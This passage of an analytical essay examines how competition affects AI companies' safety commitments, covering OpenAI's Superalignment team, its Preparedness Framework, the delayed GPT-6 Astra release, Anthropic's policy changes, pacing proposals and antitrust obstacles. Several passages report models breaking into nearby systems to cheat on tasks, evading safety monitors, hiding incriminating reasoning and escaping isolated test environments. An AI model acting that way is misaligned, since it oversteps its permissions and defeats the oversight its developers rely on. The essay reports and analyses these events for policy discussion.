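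This money depends on the success of the companies whose products it would help check. The Next Web points out that if AI shares fell, the budget for scrutinising AI would shrink just as the case for scrutiny grew. Donors who hold shares in a developer may also hesitate to fund work that would slow it down. Work that threatens AI companies' profits could therefore stay neglected even if safety funding overall becomes plentiful.

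### Objections to the formula

Nobody can directly measure the effect of research that might prevent a disaster that has never happened, so the three factors are useful for breaking a hard guess into easier ones. Some critics see no need for them, because a funder only wants to know how much good its money will do, and *Evaluation Frameworks* describes the formula as a stand-in for that. Where someone can measure a project's effect directly, as with malaria nets, they should do so.

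*Against neglectedness* argues that the formula gives too much weight to how little others are doing. A problem may have few people working on it because it is hopeless. 80,000 Hours gives the example of ageing, which causes nearly two-thirds of the world's ill health but gets little direct research, partly because many scientists think it is very hard to prevent. Companies may likewise avoid safety by design because it won't work, in which case outsiders will fail too. But if they avoid it because the benefits would take too long to reach them, outsiders should step in. Knowing that companies lack an incentive helps to separate these explanations, because it could explain the neglect even if the research would succeed.

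The formula can also mislead when a project needs a minimum amount of money. A half-built secure data centre protects nothing, so the first few million dollars may achieve less than the last few. 80,000 Hours accepts that returns can increase at a small scale but thinks this is more common within an organisation than across a whole field. For such a project, a funder should divide the estimated value of the whole programme by its cost.

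A more awkward difficulty is that a problem looks more neglected the more narrowly you define it. Multi-agent safety had no papers in the count by Delaney and colleagues, but it would have had several if they had included Google DeepMind's general research on cooperation between agents. Anyone can make a favourite project look neglected by defining it so narrowly that nobody else is working on it. The best protection is to use the same definition for all three factors, because narrowing a problem also makes it less important.

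Finally, the inputs are so uncertain that small differences in score mean nothing. 80,000 Hours is reasonably confident that one problem is a better choice than another only when it scores about 100 times higher. By that standard, problem B's tenfold advantage is too small to settle the choice. Hundredfold gaps exist between whole fields but are harder to find between two areas of AI safety research, so a funder will often have to choose on other grounds, such as which area has a good team ready to start.

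## Safety commitments under competitive pressure

A safety promise is easy to keep until it requires a company to give up revenue or a lead over rivals. If companies neglect the gravest dangers for commercial reasons, they should tend to weaken such promises once competition makes them harder to keep. Since 2023, OpenAI and Anthropic have each had to choose several times between keeping a safety promise and moving faster, and they have not always chosen speed.

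### OpenAI's fifth of its computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out within four years how people could control AI systems far more intelligent than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, one of the company's founders, led it with the researcher Jan Leike. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then.

OpenAI's commitment of 20% of its 2023 computing power was much less than a fifth of its future resources. If its computing power doubled every year, the committed amount would be 10% of the total after one year and 2.5% after three. The commitment was still a real sacrifice at the time, because the same chips could have trained the next model or served ChatGPT's customers.

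Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after announcing it. Leike wrote on X that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune, citing unnamed sources, reported the same month that the team had never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly refused its requests for more computing power. OpenAI said spreading the team's members across its other research groups would help it reach its safety goals. Sam Altman, the chief executive, agreed with Leike that the company had a lot more to do.

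The neglect argument predicts this, because the team worked on a danger that might threaten everyone but that no customer was complaining about. However, the team probably also lost influence for reasons that had little to do with competition, since Sutskever had voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023 and Altman returned within days. OpenAI never published how much computing power the team received, so outsiders cannot check Fortune's report.

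### Permission to follow a careless rival

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company may lower its safeguards in an area where a rival has released a model with High or Critical capabilities without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the rival.

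The reasoning behind the clause works fairly well for misuse, because a criminal who can already get help from one unprotected model gains little from a second. It works badly for misalignment, because each misaligned model can cause a disaster by itself. If two models each have an independent 1% chance of escaping control, the chance that at least one escapes is about 2%. A rival's carelessness therefore doesn't justify OpenAI being careless too. The condition about overall risk should prevent OpenAI from using the clause that way, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met the condition.

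Two companies with this clause could not keep undercutting each other's safeguards, since they cannot both be the more protective one. But a third company without the clause could lead both to lower their safeguards to just above its own.

In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew the commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause training powerful models if their abilities outgrew its ability to control them, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on with weaker protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world might become less safe. It promised instead to publish regular reports on the risks of its models. Chris Painter of METR told Time magazine that Anthropic seemed to be moving into "triage mode" because methods for assessing and reducing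 risk were not keeping up with the models.

Anthropic's argument is sound if a pause would not change what anyone else does. But that is hard to reconcile with Amodei's "Race to the Top", which relies on rivals copying Anthropic's good practices. If they copy its other practices, some might copy a pause. The revision also removed the promise where it mattered most, which is when a developer has serious rivals. A developer without them could pause without losing much, whether or not it had promised to.

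Anthropic's withdrawal of its promise is the clearest case of competition weakening a safety commitment, because the company itself gave competition as the reason. The withdrawal did not necessarily make Anthropic less safe overall, since a promise its leaders no longer intended to keep would have protected nobody. By withdrawing it openly, Anthropic at least let governments know not to rely on it.

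### The release of GPT-6 Astra

Six months later, OpenAI slowed down without waiting for its rivals. Its framework calls for OpenAI to "halt further development" of a model that reaches the Critical threshold for cybersecurity until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach that threshold.

OpenAI had commercial reasons to hurry, since its growth had slowed and Anthropic's sales had just passed its own. It was also dealing with the July attack on Hugging Face, which did not involve Astra. OpenAI described what it did next in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), *Path to Astra* and *Safety overview* (2026).

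| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI had concluded | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| After the July attack | Its research systems need better protection | Stopped research runs that could execute code or reach the internet, then restored them case by case; paused some training for two weeks |
| 7 August | It "cannot rule out" that Astra is Critical | Paused work on Astra that did not meet new security controls; began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent |
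| 18 August | The evidence is still preliminary | Kept its largest planned training run on hold but continued smaller ones |
| 28 August | The new requirements are in place | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Astra is Critical, and its safeguards are good enough for release | Announced that release would come soon |
| 3 September | Same | Released Astra, with its most advanced hacking abilities open only to selected users |

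OpenAI's stated reason was that its standards for monitoring, alignment and security had to stay ahead of the risks. It said the work had brought "great cost and delays" to its research. Monitoring alone added roughly 20% to the computing power used by the activity it covered. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had never before paused aspects of AI development over safety. Axios suggested that no frontier developer had previously committed to slowing one of its own models because of cyber risks.

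It is less clear whether OpenAI followed its own framework. It halted only some of Astra's development, and on a strict reading the instruction also ruled out smaller training runs. The four posts describe the protections OpenAI built for Astra and its judgement that these were sufficient, but none sets out a general Critical standard. OpenAI also said in the framework that it expected to update the document before any model reached the Critical level, but on 18 August it was still promising to do so.

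OpenAI has a reasonable defence. Until 1 September it had only failed to rule out the Critical level, and the new controls were in place by the time it made a firm finding. It had also started work on the controls early, as the framework requires for models that seem likely to cross a threshold. But OpenAI decides when a suspicion becomes a finding. It made this one 25 days after the first warning and two days before the release, so by the time the duty to halt took effect, OpenAI believed it had already done enough to lift that duty.

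The safeguards were a clear improvement on those of the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules), Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI also ran tests modelled on the July attack, giving models very hard or impossible tasks and a chance to cheat by breaking into nearby systems. Sol tried to do so in 56% of these tests when its usual safeguards were off, while Astra never tried.

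OpenAI still had some reasons to wait after these results. If each jailbreak attempt has an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who makes 20 attempts has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once, so OpenAI also needs other filters and has to watch suspicious accounts. Astra was also harder to monitor than Sol. Its written reasoning was less likely to reveal incriminating plans, and it could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to. OpenAI disclosed this on the day it released the model. On 26 September, Fortune reported that OpenAI's agents had escaped an isolated test environment again and that the company was pausing training for a second time.

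OpenAI's delay of Astra shows that a company can give up speed for safety. No law forced OpenAI to stop, and it told the White House about the delay voluntarily. But the case is weak evidence of how companies will treat dangers they can more easily ignore. OpenAI's framework lists its own infrastructure among the possible targets of a Critical model, and the July attack had just shown that its agents could take over one of its research clusters. A developer that wants to protect its own computers has a selfish reason to make such a model safe.

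### Anthropic's threshold for faster AI research

Anthropic's policy threshold for accelerated AI research is met when the rate of AI progress doubles, according to SmarterX. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the acceleration probably came from AI helping with the research.

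METR also criticised Anthropic's August risk report for understating the acceleration. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended share prospectus that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A company that waits for proof from its current models could act too late.

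Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because publishing it might speed up other developers. That is a good safety reason, but the redactions also protect trade secrets, and outsiders cannot tell how much each motive contributed.

Anthropic's admission that it had crossed the threshold is weak evidence of how far it would go for safety, and what it did afterwards is better evidence. The finding came nine days before its shares began trading, when bad news would have been expensive, but investors might well have considered it good news, since Anthropic's business plan seems to depend on using AI to improve AI. Anthropic also had a legal reason to disclose what it knew, because companies that mislead investors in a prospectus can face lawsuits.

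On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one. It also delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Citing Reuters, Parekh (2026) notes in *AI* that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. If everything else took no time, a 14-day wait would still allow 26 rounds of improvement a year, while a wait of 60 to 90 days would allow four to six. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. One morning's trading proves little, but investors evidently did not expect the limit to hurt the company much.

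A company that believes a 60-day wait is necessary but adopts a 14-day one is behaving as the collective action argument predicts. It waits 14 days even if its competitors don't, and asks the government to require 60 days of every company.

### Proposals to slow down together

Several proposals in 2026 aimed at pacing, which means limiting how fast AI improves without stopping development. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", as Fortune (2026) reported. They asked the American government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if necessary. The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Soon afterwards, Altman said on a podcast that the industry might have to pace development to give society time to "harden" against new capabilities, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's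 dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

On 12 September, Amodei proposed three steps. First, each frontier developer would give outside evaluators, such as METR, the same kind of access its employees have, so that they could check whether it was keeping its promises. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with help from their governments. Finally, democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately and made the other two depend on others.

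Amodei also explained why he had not supported a slowdown in 2023. Models then could not deceive people or act independently in any serious way, so he thought researchers would have learned little from extra time. He compares studying alignment on those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can misbehave in instructive ways, and he thinks an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the danger. This is a better argument for slowing down than a general wish for caution, because it gives a use for the time. It also implies that a slowdown achieves little if companies spend the time on something else.

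The leaders of three rival developers, Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, publicly agreed with Amodei's proposals the same day. President Trump disagreed, dismissing talk of AI endangering humanity as a "HOAX" and questioning why companies would ask for regulation that might bankrupt them.

On 29 September the White House announced an agreement with six companies on "super intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* adds that the White House was considering whether to make the terms binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Amodei was more positive and said the accord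 supported steps similar to his outside evaluators. Audits may catch a company that breaks its own rules, but they do not limit how fast it moves, so the accord leaves the race largely as it was.

In his second essay, Amodei set out five elements for a federal law: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a wider duty to pace development. He would let states pass stricter laws and keep developers liable for harm even if they complied with the federal one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports both positions. But he thinks Anthropic's own standards are still "woefully inadequate", so other companies racing to match them would not make AI safe. He also notes Amodei's admission that Anthropic can influence rivals without being ahead of them, which weakens Anthropic's case for racing to lead.

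### The antitrust obstacle

American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to compete less. A company can slow down on its own, but two companies that agree to slow down may be breaking the law. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) warned that fear of prosecution could discourage even useful cooperation, such as joint safety tests. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) raised the same concern about a coordinated pause, an idea Anthropic had recently floated.

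On 18 September, less than three months after that article, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division in California, seeking to represent other subscribers nationwide. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their claim that the companies agreed to slow down, mainly through Amodei's essay and his rivals' replies on 12 September. The plaintiffs say slower progress makes their subscriptions less valuable. They do not object to a company slowing down alone, or to companies asking Congress for rules or an exemption. They say competition makes each company answer for its own conduct, and their lawyer argues that leaving safety to private deals between AI companies could get everyone killed.

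The plaintiffs would have to show that there was an agreement. Public statements by four executives that slowing down is a good idea do not necessarily amount to one. However, ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI representatives told journalists they had talked with companies including Anthropic and Google about pausing development. Talks alone are not an agreement either, but the plaintiffs' lawyers will probably ask what was said.

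An agreement between AI companies might break antitrust law even if its motive is good. In 1978, the US Supreme Court ruled against a professional society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The court replied that competitors cannot defend a restriction by arguing that competition itself is harmful. AI companies could argue that an agreement on safety tests leaves them free to compete on everything else, but an agreement to improve their models more slowly would be much harder to defend.

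Amodei foresaw the problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law before starting. Both can be right, because a developer can admit outside evaluators or delay its own model without consulting anyone, but it probably needs the government's help to agree with rivals on a speed limit. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said "there is no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption.

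A law that imposed the same limit on every developer would avoid the problem, because companies would be complying with the law rather than with an agreement among themselves. The lawsuit therefore strengthens the case for legislation, but it also gives companies an excuse to do nothing until legislation passes.

### Do warnings serve the companies' interests?

Some critics think executives warn about catastrophe because it helps their companies. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes Amodei's concern is genuine but secondary to his commercial ambitions, arguing that Amodei was not worried enough to postpone Anthropic's stock-market listing. He says all of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic, partly because they would require rivals to adopt practices Anthropic already has. He expects Anthropic to revise the proposals if they ever hinder it.

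Karpf's most specific criticism is of the embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, but Karpf replies that banks accept supervisors because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He also asks who would pay AI evaluators. Many would soon apply for jobs at the company if they earned a fifth of what the staff beside them earned, but the money for equal pay would probably come from people with a stake in the company's success. He is reminded of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

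The Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, noted that the warnings came shortly before the midterm elections and while the companies were preparing to sell shares. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, said that talk of existential risk distracts from harm that is already happening, such as the use of AI in war. Anthropic answered that it had called for regulation for several years, and OpenAI pointed out that it had recently paused training.

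Alexander replies that the suspicion of a corporate plot is plainly false, and his best evidence comes from people with no financial reason to raise the alarm. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning, began warning the public in 2023, and Hinton left Google to do so. The third, Yann LeCun, runs an AI company and says he is not worried. Daniel Kokotajlo risked about $2 million in shares when he left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it. Jacob Coxon, who quit Anthropic in September 2026 and called for a pause, probably gave up millions too.

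Alexander also shows that Amodei was worried long before he had a company to promote. In 2013, when he did not work in technology, he took part in a long debate about the dangers of superintelligence. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he spoke publicly about getting AI organisations to cooperate on safety. Alexander adds that faking such worries to promote a company would be a very stupid plot. That is plausible, since most companies do not win customers by telling them that the product might kill everyone.

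This convincingly rebuts the claim that the warnings are invented, but it does not address Karpf's criticism, because he accepts that Amodei is sincere. A sincere person can still prefer the rules that suit his company, perhaps without noticing. So the warnings should carry roughly the weight that independent experts give them, while the companies' proposals need the same scrutiny as any other lobbying.

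One way to judge the proposals is by whether they would burden the companies backing them. By that test, Amodei's proposal for a legal speed limit more than four times as long as Anthropic's own and his opposition to weakening liability count in his favour. OpenAI's support for the Illinois bill that would protect developers from liability for mass casualties counts against the company. But the test is imperfect, because a rule that hurts every company can still help one of them if it hurts its rivals more.

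### Decisions that outsiders never see

In all four cases, the public knows only what a company announced, what an evaluator could publish or what former employees chose to reveal. If Leike had resigned quietly, OpenAI might have been known for devoting a fifth of its computing power to alignment. For every promise that fails publicly, there may be several decisions outsiders never hear about, such as a cancelled test or a safety project that managers never approved.

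Good decisions can also go unseen. Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that the company sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, but says it does not always do so. Neither can show how often it does, because no one has a list of all the occasions when it faced such a choice.

It is also hard to tell how much the companies gave up through the announced delays. OpenAI had not given a release date for Astra before the first warning. If it had planned to release the model in early August, the delay was about four weeks, but if it had planned on early September, there was hardly any delay. Anthropic would likewise lose nothing from its six-week postponement if the necessary chips were not going to be ready until January.

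With those limits, the cases still support part of the neglect argument. Competition changed what companies were willing to promise, as Anthropic said when it revised its policy. In their July statement, AI company staff also acknowledged "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. And OpenAI took costly precautions against hacking, which threatened its own systems, but did not keep its team for controlling superintelligence. This is what one would expect if companies respond mainly to dangers that could hurt them soon.

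Other explanations fit the same pattern. Hacking ability is easier to test than control over a machine that does not exist yet, so even a company with no interest in profit might address hacking first. OpenAI also had far more capable models in 2026 than in 2024, and it had been through a serious accident. Four well-known cases from two companies are not enough to distinguish between these explanations, and they provide no evidence about Google DeepMind, Meta or SpaceX's AI division. None of the cases involved a sacrifice of more than a few months, so nobody knows whether a developer would hold back a finished model for a year while a rival sold one.

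Outside evaluators could reveal more of these decisions if they had the access Amodei proposes and income independent of the company. They could record how much computing power safety staff requested and received, which tests managers shortened, and when each model was originally due for release. Such a record from 2023 would have shown how much of the promised 20% Leike's team received.
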